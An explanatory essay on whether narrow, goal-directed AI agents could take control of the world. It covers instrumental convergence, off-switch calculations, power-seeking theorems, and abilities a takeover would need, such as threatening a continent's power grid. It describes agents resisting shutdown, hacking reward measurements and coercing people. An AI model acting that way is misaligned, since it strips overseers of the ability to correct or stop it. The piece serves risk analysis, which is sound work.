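# Could narrow AI agents take control, and how would that differ from takeover by general AI?

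## What do takeover, agency and narrowness mean here?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, rather than people, decide what happens to the world. Most of the scenarios researchers study involve systems that are both agentic and general. Agentic systems pursue goals by planning and acting over several steps with little human direction. General systems are competent in most of the domains where people are.

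A takeover may not need both agency and general capability. When Sam Clarke and Sammy Martin compared seven prominent takeover scenarios in 2021, all seven concerned highly agentic, generally capable systems. In a footnote, they asked for more scenarios about "agentic, narrow AI", which they thought had received little discussion. Takeover by systems with no agency seemed implausible to them. A narrow agent pursues goals but is good at only one or a few things. Such agents already exist. The philosopher Adam Bales points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that AI systems already drive cars, trade stocks and operate military drones, at least as prototypes.

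### What counts as a takeover

Clarke and Martin define takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future and have goals that are not desirable by human standards. A drone-control program that killed thousands of people by mistake would have caused a disaster but not a takeover, because people would still decide what happened next. It would also not be a takeover if AI systems ran the world towards ends that people endorsed, though one might object to that on other grounds.

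The definition leaves open how the systems come to control these decisions. Bales uses "takeover" more strictly, for cases where AI systems actively seize power. The difference matters for narrow agents because a system with no skill in politics or war could hardly mount a coup, but people might still gradually hand decisions to it, and the looser definition would count the result as takeover.

Having undesirable goals is usually called misalignment, meaning that a system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways misalignment can arise. Developers may specify the goal badly, or the system may learn a different goal that happens to produce the right behaviour in training but the wrong behaviour afterwards.

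Bales's distinction between two kinds of power helps describe what people would lose in a takeover. Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and power-over is the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. One person can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains power-to by growing rich, and the patients gain some as well. Power-over can also be harmless, as when a good basketball coach directs the players with their consent and for their benefit. Bales calls power-over domination when it is illegitimate, and domination always leaves somebody with less power.

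The usual argument that AI systems would seek power concerns power-to. It rests on instrumental goals, which a system pursues because they help it achieve other goals. Money and staying switched on, for example, help with nearly any project. Bales points out that even if this argument is right, it doesn't show that people would lose power. To show that, one must also show that the systems would acquire power over people, or that they would gain or use their power-to in ways that reduce people's power-to. A trading program that amassed a fortune would have a great deal of power-to, but whether anyone else had less would depend on how it made the money and what it did with it.

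Bales describes two forms of human disempowerment besides domination. People are incapacitated when they can no longer build decent lives for themselves, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter. They are disenfranchised when humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Clarke and Martin's definition is closest to disenfranchisement, which can occur without the other two. Bales imagines people keeping the Earth and living well on it while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. These people are not incapacitated, but they have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment.

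One of Bales's arguments is relevant to narrow agents, although he does not make the connection himself. He thinks a system has reason to seek power over people mainly when it is strong enough to prevail but still has something to gain from human labour or something to fear from human interference. A far more capable system could do everything itself and might have little use for controlling anyone. In a footnote he adds that a system might be strong in the respects that let it seize power but weak in others, so that human labour remained valuable to it. Such a system would closely resemble a powerful narrow agent. For example, a system that could break into any computer network but could not maintain a power station would need people to keep the electricity on. It might coerce them or simply pay them. Bales thinks trade could often be the less risky choice for an AI system, since people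 would fight back against force with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

Researchers say a system has a decisive strategic advantage if it can overcome all opposition and control the future. Such a system could take over alone. Clarke and Martin's definition of takeover does not require this advantage, since the decisive choices could also end up spread across many systems, none of them dominant.

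### What makes a system an agent

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, show that even the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI emphasizes independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic emphasizes language models directing their own steps and use of tools, such as a web browser. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. People also use "agent" loosely for both a program that calls one tool and a program that works through a long plan.

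Bengio and colleagues' account of agency is more useful for thinking about takeover, because they start from what would make an agent dangerous. They say agency depends on three factors, each of which comes in degrees.

A system's affordances are the actions open to it, and so the outcomes it can bring about. For example, a person with locked-in syndrome may think as well as anyone but cannot act on the world.

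Goal-directedness means preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier that learns only to match its probabilities to the data has no such preference, but it acquires a small one if its designers give one category double weight. Language models are harder to classify. A model that has only learned to continue human text has no goals of its own in this sense, though developers usually add some through further training on human feedback. Even without that training, a user can make the model behave in a goal-directed way by including a goal in every input and carrying out whatever the model proposes.

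Intelligence, the remaining factor, covers knowledge, memory, learning and the ability to reason from what one knows.

Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three factors to pose a serious risk of escaping human control, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk. This is hard to dispute when a factor is removed completely, since something that cannot act, or prefers nothing, or knows nothing, will not take over anything. Real restrictions are only partial, though, and the same paper is more guarded about narrow agents. They write that narrowing a system's intelligence cannot eliminate the risk, and that people might operate such agents safely if the limits on their capabilities make loss of control unlikely enough. How reassuring this is depends on how likely that condition is to be met, which they do not try to estimate.

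### Generality, and a grid of four systems

In their scheme, developers make a system narrow by restricting its intelligence. They either train it on a limited dataset for one task or distil a small specialised model from a general one. But treating intelligence as a single factor combines depth and breadth of competence, which need separate measures because a strong chess program is extremely capable within chess and useless outside it.

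Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches some target level of performance, according to an influential definition by Morris and colleagues, quoted in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025). Whether a system counts as general therefore depends on the target, which can be set low enough to include most chatbots or high enough to exclude every system. This is one reason the term "artificial general intelligence" is so ambiguous. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes it as a frequent shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a rough practical test for narrowness. If the context or task changes slightly, somebody will generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it performs well again.

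Researchers disagree somewhat about whether breadth is part of agency. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions of "agenticness" (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, and consistency over time), none of which is breadth of competence. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include generality among the properties that constitute agency, so a narrow agent is by definition less of an agent. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, reads the letters of AGI as three separate properties, autonomy, generality and intelligence, and locates the danger where all three are high. Investigating whether takeover requires generality also means separating generality from agency, because otherwise the definition of agency would determine the answer.

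Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of system:

| | Narrow competence | Broad competence |
|---|---|---|
| **Agentic** | A Waymo self-driving car | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model, with tools |
| **Non-agentic** | AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins | ChatGPT-3.5, answering questions in a chat window |

The Waymo car drives to a destination through traffic without a driver, and can do nothing else. AlphaFold matches or beats human experts at one scientific problem, but it only takes in a sequence and outputs a structure, and takes no further action. The two language models in the right-hand column can both translate, write code and give advice. They differ mainly in that one only produces text for a person to read, while the other can also operate a computer.

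### Both properties come in degrees

The grid is tidier than the systems in it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score three of these four, along with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, on scales that run from 0 to 5:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
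| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. At a score of 2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to step in at any time. At 4, the system does everything itself in certain circumstances, and a person takes over outside them. Efficacy combines how much control a system has over its environment with how consequential that environment is. Acting inside a simulation counts least, acting through people counts more, and acting directly on physical things counts most. Slight control over physical objects therefore scores 3, the same as moderate influence through people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one aim directly, through breaking a large aim into many subgoals and balancing them, to generating new goals without limit. For generality, the lowest score above zero means a single speciality, such as one game. A score of 2 means a family of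 closely related tasks, 3 means several different domains, and 4 requires the ability to handle most human cognitive tasks.

Neither language model is fully general by that last standard, and calling them "broad" in the grid somewhat overstates their range. They date from 2022 and 2024, and later models can do a wider range of tasks.

The scores also don't fit the usual division between agents and non-agents. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo on goal complexity and on efficacy, because its answers influence people, even though most people would call AlphaGo an agent and ChatGPT-3.5 a question-answerer. AlphaGo scores higher only on autonomy. The Waymo car matches or exceeds Claude on every scale except generality. By these scores, a narrow system can be more agentic than a broad one, so we can't argue that narrow agents are harmless on the grounds that they are only weakly agentic.

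An AI system can also become more agentic without becoming more general. Between ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude with tools, the ratings for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity each rise by one point, while generality stays the same. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel attribute the change to tools and better reasoning. They add that the same underlying model may have very different profiles depending on the environment and tools developers give it. A label such as "non-agentic" therefore describes a deployment at a particular time, and a developer can quickly make it false by connecting the model to a browser.

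These numbers are the two authors' judgements, not measurements, and they call their efficacy scale a heuristic that needs refinement. The ordering seems sensible, but a difference of one point should carry little weight. Their claim that highly specialised agents are unlikely to cause systemic effects across several sectors is less convincing, because their own example of the highest level of efficacy includes controllers of critical infrastructure. A program that ran an electricity grid might be able to do nothing else, but its failures would still affect every sector that uses power.

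### Three things people call narrow

"Narrow" can describe what a system is good at, what it is trying to do, or what it can act on. Clarke and Martin had the first sense in mind, since their variable was how generally capable the systems are. An agent that is narrow in this sense is competent at only a small range of tasks. AlphaGo, for example, cannot transfer its skill even to closely related games.

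A narrow *goal* is confined to one task, and a general system can have one as easily as a specialised system can. Suppose a user asks a language-model agent only to book a train ticket. The model still has what it learned about programming, law and human psychology. If the quickest way to get the ticket were to exploit a fault in the booking site, or to lie to the operator about a sick relative, the agent would know enough to find that option. AlphaGo, which has narrow competence, could not have won a match by bribing its opponent, because it represents positions on a board and nothing about the people playing. Evidence that a general model misbehaved while doing a small job is therefore evidence about narrow goals, and much weaker evidence about what a system with narrow competence would do.

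A system can also combine narrow competence with an unbounded goal. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system that aims to make money, where more is always better and there are no constraints on when or how. Such a system might need competence only in markets. He contrasts it with a system that has to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade.

Narrow *affordances* are different from narrow competence. An AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades may know as much as one that executes them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use this example to show how much the difference matters when the trades are worth millions. ChatGPT-3.5 in its chat window has broad competence but few affordances, while the grid controller has very little competence outside its field but has the means to black out a country.

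However, a system's competence can expand its affordances. Bengio and colleagues observe that a system on an isolated computer still has some affordances, because it interacts with the people who operate it, and that skills such as persuasion and hacking open up further actions. Restrictions on affordances should therefore hold better against a narrow agent than against a general one. A chess program on an isolated machine will stay there because it doesn't model the machine or anyone it could persuade. The exception is an agent whose narrow skill is persuasion or hacking, since a system would need those skills to expand its own affordances.

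A goal can be confined to one task and still be large. Bales notes that the size of a goal depends partly on whether a system cares about minuscule increases in the probability of achieving it. For a system that does, there is always another precaution that would make success slightly more likely, even if the task is a single game. AlphaGo's goal was to make winning as probable as possible, but it could pursue that goal only by placing stones.

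## Why would a narrow agent seek influence beyond its task?

Most people who expect AI agents to seek power think the agents would want it as an instrumental goal, a means to achieving something else. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that a few instrumental goals, including survival and acquiring resources, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals, which it pursues for their own sake. If this claim, known as instrumental convergence, is true, developers could end up with a power-seeking agent just by giving it an ordinary job.

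Omohundro and Bostrom had very capable general agents in mind. Whether the argument also covers a narrow agent depends on which of its steps still hold:

- The agent has a goal.
- More resources, or continued operation, would help it achieve that goal.
- The agent can represent the fact that they would help.
- It has actions that would secure them.
- Nothing else it values outweighs the gain.

A program that trades shares to maximise the profit in an account would benefit from both more capital and more time. It represents prices, orders and its own balance, and it can buy and sell, so it has reason to build up its balance in order to place larger trades later. The same argument does not apply to continued operation, because nothing in the program represents the engineer who can stop it. A chess program guards its queen for much the same reason that the trading program builds up capital.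 Narrow agents therefore already have instrumental goals, and the difficult question is whether those goals would ever extend beyond the task.

### What staying switched on is worth

Suppose an agent earns 1 unit in each period it operates, and after each period there is a 2% chance that its operator switches it off for good. The agent discounts the future by 0.99, so a unit in the next period is worth 0.99 to it now, a unit in the period after that 0.99², and so on. Allowing for the risk of switch-off as well, each period is worth 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.9702 times as much as the one before. The expected total is

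1 + 0.9702 + 0.9702² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9702) ≈ 33.6

If nobody could switch the agent off, the total would be 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The agent could therefore give up as much as about 66 units to remove the off switch and still end up with a higher total than if it left the switch in place. With a 2% risk of being switched off each period, the agent is more likely to be off than on after 35 periods.

The result depends heavily on how far ahead the agent's goal extends. With a discount of 0.5, an agent facing the same risk expects 1.96 units instead of 2, so it gains only 0.04 by removing the switch. A task with a fixed end has a similar effect. An agent that weighs all periods equally but finishes after ten expects about 9.15 units instead of 10.

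So far the attempt to remove the switch has been certain to work. Suppose instead that the attempt is free but may fail, and that the operator responds to a failed attempt by switching the agent off before it earns anything. The agent should then try only if its chance of success is high enough:

| Agent | Expected total with the switch | Expected total without it | Gain from removing it | Chance of success needed |
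|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount of 0.99, no end date | 33.6 | 100 | 66.4 | 34% |
| No discount, ends after ten periods | 9.15 | 10 | 0.85 | 91% |
| Discount of 0.5, no end date | 1.96 | 2 | 0.04 | 98% |

An agent that is weak outside its domain will rarely have a 98% chance of outwitting its operator, but it might have a 34% chance if the switch is badly protected. Long-running tasks, such as managing a fund or a power grid, are therefore more worrying than short ones, even if the agent is equally skilled at both.

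All these figures assume that the agent's world model includes the off switch. If it doesn't, the agent computes a total of 100 whether or not it interferes with the switch, so it computes zero gain from interfering. The operator can still turn the agent off, and the agent will have made no plan to prevent this.

In an intermediate case, an agent might learn from experience that 2% of its periods end in silence, but not why. It would then correctly expect 33.6 units, and it might hurry to earn them sooner. But if no action in its model changes the 2%, it would still see no gain from trying to prevent the silence. It has a reason to resist only if it represents a link between the switch and something it can do.

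### Which prerequisites narrowness removes

Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists what an AI system would need before it would be rational for it to try to take over the world. The same list works for milder behaviour, such as interfering with shutdown, if one substitutes that behaviour for takeover. His prerequisites concern the system's agency, the content of its goals, and its incentives. He doesn't discuss narrow systems separately, but it is fairly easy to see how narrow competence bears on each item:

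| Group | Prerequisite | Effect of narrow competence |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | The system can search over plans, choose one and execute it | None; chess programs do this well |
| Agency | Planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand | None |
| Agency | Its later behaviour is coherent enough to carry the plan through | None |
| Agency | Its search includes plans for taking over | Usually removes this |
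| Goals | Some of its goals concern outcomes in the world | Depends on the task |
| Goals | Its goals reach far enough ahead for takeover to succeed and pay off | Depends on the task |
| Incentives | Its best takeover plan looks better to it than its best alternative | Mixed |

Narrowness mainly affects which plans a system considers. A system can only consider taking over if it knows enough about the world to recognise a path to power and the benefits of following it. Researchers call this knowledge strategic awareness. Carlsmith points out that a system may fail to consider takeover for two different reasons. Someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't consider conquering the world first, and would reject the idea if it came up. A sociopath who feels no guilt might never think of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the thought occurred.

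A narrow agent may be more like the sociopath. The trading program in the earlier example has no value that weighs against disabling its off switch. It leaves the switch alone only because its world model doesn't include it. That safety can disappear when developers improve the world model, for instance by letting the agent read the firm's internal messages to help it predict trades. Its goal would be the same, but it might now learn who can shut it down and what makes them do so.

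Narrowness has less effect on the content of an agent's goals. A chess program's goal concerns only the board, but a power grid controller's goal concerns the physical world, and the controller may run for decades. Carlsmith considers the time horizon a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk, which often assume that a system will care about the whole future. Training a system to make money over the next year gives it some concern for that year, but not necessarily for the whole future.

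Carlsmith considers five factors in an AI's incentive to take over: how good its best harmless option is, how much it would value having taken over, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, and how bad failure would be. Narrow competence lowers the chance of success, but it may also remove the objections, because an agent that doesn't represent people can't have scruples about deceiving or injuring them. Developers of a narrow agent would have to rely on restricting its actions rather than on its scruples.

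Much of the literature ignores these trade-offs because it assumes that takeover would be easy. In one of Bostrom's examples, an agent told to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. As Carlsmith notes, this makes sense only if takeover has almost no downside. Even a 1% chance that the attempt would get the agent shut down and its paperclip destroyed would make the plan much less attractive. The same applies to an agent that keeps finding one more precaution to take for a small task, since seizing power is a poor precaution if it endangers the task.

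### Can an agent acquire the habit without the understanding?

Like AlphaGo, a chess engine represents only the board, so it has no plan concerning its operator. More computing power would let it look further ahead in the game, but it would still be looking only at the game. (Language models playing chess are a different case, because they know what a computer is.)

Even an agent that represents only its task can learn to seek influence, because training can reward an action that gains influence even if the agent has no model of why the action works. Suppose an agent in a small simulated grid must reach a goal square. The direct route earns 40 points, but it passes an off switch that stops the agent half the time and leaves it with nothing, so the average is 20. A longer route passes a button that disables the switch, and it earns 35 points every time. The agent doesn't plan. Its training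 program keeps a running average of the points that follow each move and makes moves with higher averages more likely. If the agent happens to press the button often enough, it will come to do so on every run, even though it never represents an off switch or an operator.

Early safety researchers ran experiments in simple grids much like this one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a case from a 2017 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, in which an agent received more reward when it saw fewer unwatered tomatoes. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. This gave it control over the measurement that determined its reward, a small form of influence beyond the task its designers intended.

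In another of Thorstad's examples, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent learned to pursue keys as well as chests, and in environments with many keys it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Keys are an instrumental resource because each one opens a chest, but training had evidently led the agent to pursue them even when they were no longer useful.

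So an agent may not need to represent the benefits of influence if its training has rewarded the behaviour that brings them. But a habit is much more limited than a plan. The agent in the imaginary grid learned to press the button because the button was there during training, the agent happened to try it, and it lost points when it was switched off. If the operator moved the switch, the agent would keep going to the old button, whereas a planner that understood the switch would look for a new way to disable it. Further training in the new layout could produce a new habit, though, so an agent that keeps learning after its release is a greater concern than one whose training has ended.

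Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about advanced AI from failures like the one with the keys. He notes that many of the examples involve very simple systems, and that such errors become rarer as systems learn from a wider range of situations. He adds that any current language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests. This may be a fair reply about general systems, but it gives little reassurance about narrow agents, which by definition lack the broad training his argument relies on.

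### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove instrumental convergence mathematically. The best-known theorems are by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021). *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates them in simplified form, then criticises them.

Turner and colleagues model the world as a finite set of states. The agent's actions move it from one state to another, and each state carries a reward. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor γ, which plays the same role as the 0.99 in the switch-off example. They define the power of a state *s* as

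Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, V*(*s*) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect starting from there, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(*s*) means that a state doesn't count as powerful just because being in it is rewarded. The factor at the front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state gives an agent power if the agent could do well from there under many different goals.

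Turner and colleagues make claims about "most" goals by taking a set of rewards and considering the ways of swapping them between states. They prove that if the futures open from one state include a copy of all the futures open from another, the first state has at least as much power under most of these swaps. They also prove that if two actions lead into separate regions, and one region contains a copy of the other, moving into the larger region is the best choice at least as often.

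Such models have a consequence for off switches because they normally represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave. Suppose an agent cares only about which of four states it ends up in. One of them is "off", and it can reach the other three only by staying on. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these states. "Off" receives the highest reward in 6 of these assignments, so staying on is better in the other 18. If there were more states that the agent could reach only by staying on, staying on would be better in a larger proportion of assignments.

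In an earlier model, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) divide the universe into regions, and the agent's goal may concern only some of them. They show that if the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and could achieve more elsewhere by using that region's resources, every optimal strategy uses them. Thorstad finds this plausible but unsurprising, and gives the example that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning.

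The result seems to apply naturally to narrow goals, because an agent with a narrow goal is indifferent to nearly everything. However, Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume their agent can act in every region of the world. An agent with narrow competence might be just as indifferent to the rest of the world but unable to extract anything from it.

### How far the theorems reach

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems don't establish enough to support the argument for catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove that keeping options open, including by avoiding shutdown, is the better strategy for most goals. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents that value future rewards almost as much as immediate ones (γ close to 1) would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Even if that conjecture is true, taking some resources is far less than permanently disempowering humanity.

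Thorstad also shows how much the results depend on how the modeller divides up the world. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. We could then make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. The alternative is that a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but then we can't infer much from the original model having only one "off" state.

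Thorstad also objects that swapping rewards between states tells us little about how any particular agent will behave. An agent that values being off above everything else will shut itself down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have made it stay on. He compares this to a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. That depends on how the person came to have those values, and the theorems leave out training, the process that shapes an AI agent's values. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that most reward settings would also train real agents to seek power, but Thorstad notes that this goes well beyond what anyone has proved.

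These objections seem strong against using the theorems to predict catastrophe from general AI, but weaker when the theorems are applied to narrow agents. Thorstad complains that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity while modelling them with simple reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, similarly regards the assumption that agents maximise a discounted sum of rewards as a limitation. But many narrow agents are simple reinforcement learners that their designers trained to maximise a sum of this kind, so the model describes them fairly well.

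The theorems give an agent a reason to stay on only when the model includes a state for "off" and an action that avoids it. A narrow agent's model may not include such a state. A chess engine's states are positions on the board, so the theorems might explain why it keeps its pieces mobile, but they imply nothing about how it would act toward its operator.

### Useful goals and pursued goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom conflated: that power would be useful to an agent with almost any goal, and that it would be rational for the agent to pursue power. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he values the time it would take more than the money and might well fail anyway. Even if power would be useful to an agent, whether it is rational to pursue it also depends on what the agent would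 have to give up, the risks and the alternatives.

He gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or improve its own intelligence, because doing either would delay the delivery.

Thorstad makes a similar distinction and adds another, between pursuing some power and pursuing enough to disempower humanity. He agrees that money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. He thinks advanced systems might have comparable restraints. When he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. An answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a system would act, but this one shows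 that the model can recognise the moral objection.

That answer isn't available to a narrow agent. It might still hold back because seeking influence would interfere with its own task, as with the milk, or because it has no suitable action. The final step of the original argument, that nothing outweighs the gain, is therefore easier to satisfy for a narrow agent than for a general one. But the earlier steps, which require the agent to represent the gain and be able to secure it, are much harder.

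Gallow also tests instrumental convergence formally. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and models our ignorance of her desires by drawing them at random. He proves that in any one-off choice between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either. In more complicated decisions, she leans towards actions that leave less to chance. When she faces a series of decisions, she leans towards actions that give her more choices later, and in many cases towards keeping her present desires.

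None of these is quite a bias towards survival or power. Suppose Sia can either end the game safely or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she plays and survives, she faces the same choice again. Gallow finds that she is more likely to play, because playing leads to more choices. He also warns against confusing "more likely than the alternative" with "likely". Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

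Even the tendency to keep one's goals is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Anyone who expects an agent to resist retraining because rationality requires it to keep its goals would need to answer this argument. Sharadin raises a more basic difficulty in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and Sharadin doubts that existing accounts support the alarming conclusions. This is less of a problem for an agent that maximises a number, as in the switch-off example, because whatever raises the expected number promotes the goal.

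Modeling an agent's desires as random is reasonable when we know nothing about the agent, but we usually know more about a narrow one. The developers of a trading program know what they rewarded it for, how long it will run and what it can observe. This knowledge isn't conclusive, because a system may learn something different from what its developers intended, as the case of the keys shows. But the developers can use it to estimate directly how valuable staying on would be to the program, without considering what most possible agents would do.

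Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is a convergent goal. He accepts that the claim often has little predictive value, because without knowing an agent's goals we can't always say which of its options gives it more power. He expects the claim to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. A single narrow agent will rarely have such a chance, but it could still have reason to disable its off switch if its task is long and it knows how.

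## Which abilities does a takeover need, and could an agent have only some of them?

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) describes the kind of AI system he thinks could disempower humanity. It has advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but it doesn't have to be generally intelligent.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion and military strategy. Playing chess better than any human would not count.

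Agentic planning means using a model of the world to plan how to achieve goals. Carlsmith thinks AlphaGo and various self-driving cars meet this fairly low standard, while thermostats and forest fires do not.

Strategic awareness, the knowledge a system needs to recognise a path to power, is a more demanding requirement. A strategically aware system could predict, about as well as a human, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It would also have to use those predictions in its planning. Carlsmith thinks AlphaGo and self-driving cars both lack strategic awareness.

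Because a "set of tasks" can contain a single task, the capability condition, read literally, covers a program that hacks better than any human and does everything else poorly. Carlsmith made the condition loose on purpose. He wanted to describe what a dangerous system must have, and he accepts that some systems with all three properties would not be very threatening. The superhuman hacker might therefore satisfy his conditions and still have no realistic way of taking over. He knows of no good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. He personally favours a stricter threshold, at which machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than people. That requires general ability, at least from the machines taken together.

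### How much breadth strategic awareness brings back

Just to predict what would happen if it resisted being switched off, an agent has to know something about a wide range of subjects: its own hardware, the people who run it, and how companies and governments respond when a machine disobeys.

Knowing about a field is different from being able to work in it, though. A political journalist may understand how governments fall without being able to bring one down. In principle, an agent could have broad knowledge of the world but only one strong skill, and so be narrow in what it could do.

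In practice, strategic understanding is hard to separate from broad competence. An agent that can answer questions about people, firms and states as well as a human can is competent in several domains, even if it can't act in them. Developers usually give systems this knowledge by training them on large amounts of internet text, which also teaches them much else. Carlsmith observes that such training seems poorly suited to limiting what a system understands about its strategic situation.

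An agent with smaller ambitions would need less awareness. The trading program that reads its firm's messages could learn to stop people from switching it off without knowing anything about governments. It would be seeking power within one company, which is far less than taking over the world.

### Prepotent AI

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch and Krueger (2020) also define a category of AI without starting from general intelligence. They call an AI technology "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and no group of people could then stop or reverse the transformation, even if everyone in the group agreed to try. A technology can be prepotent even if people can steer the transformation.

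Critch and Krueger suggest several capabilities that might make a system prepotent. One is technological autonomy, the ability to outdo the world's best scientists, engineers and industry professionals, all working together, at original research and engineering. It is hard to see how such a system could be narrow in the ordinary sense. Another is social acumen, the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources. They point out how much one man's words contributed to the Holocaust. A system with this ability might be very poor at engineering, but it would have to know a lot about its audiences.

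Fast replication is the ability that best fits a narrow agent. A system might copy itself and consume physical resources faster than people could respond. Critch and Krueger compare this to a virus that kills a large animal. They describe getting past the immune system as a domain-specific problem, which the virus can solve without being more intelligent than the animal in any natural sense.

The virus shows that something simple can destroy something far more capable, but it is a weaker model of takeover because it has no goals and makes no decisions. Critch and Krueger deliberately define AI systems loosely enough to include things that aren't agents, so a runaway process that wrecked civilisation and left nobody in charge could be prepotent. It would not be a takeover under Clarke and Martin's definition, because no AI system would be making the important decisions.

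A virus also relies on its host's cells to copy itself. A program that spread from computer to computer would likewise rely on machines and electricity that people provide, and it would stop spreading if people stopped providing them. To replicate without that help, it would have to mine, refine and manufacture, which would require many more skills.

### Extinction, catastrophe and control

In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tried to work out how an AI system could kill every human being. They examined only whether it could succeed, not whether it would try.

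Nuclear weapons would probably not kill everyone, even if a system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive. A combination of diseases could perhaps kill nearly everyone, but the system would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Another possible method is to release industrial gases that warm the planet far more per ton than carbon dioxide does. A few hundred million tons of these, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere on Earth habitable, but the system would have to get them made without the authorities noticing.

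Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

- It has extinction as an objective.
- It controls the key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants.
- It can persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing for long enough.
- It can keep operating without people once society collapses.

Keeping power stations, mines and chip factories running without people would be especially difficult for a narrow agent, because it takes a very wide range of skills. An agent would need this ability to cause extinction, but not to take control, since it could leave people alive and have them do the work. Control of physical systems would still matter, though an agent might get it by persuading the people who already operate them.

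*Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that extinction would be easy once an AI system had control, because the system could order part of the population to kill the rest and could take as long as it liked. This seems right if people would have to obey. The hard part would then be gaining control, and RAND's list was not designed to measure how hard that is.

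An agent could do terrible damage without gaining control. The researcher Kaj Sotala uses the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to cause a catastrophe, though not necessarily enough to control the future. This is a lower threshold than decisive strategic advantage, and a narrow agent could reach it much more easily. For example, an agent that could cut off electricity across a continent might kill millions of people.

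To turn that destructive power into control, the agent would have to use it as a threat. It would have to know what people want to protect, convince them it would carry out the threat, and notice whether they were complying or secretly building a defence. An agent that knew only about power grids would not have these social skills.

### Can one ability buy the others?

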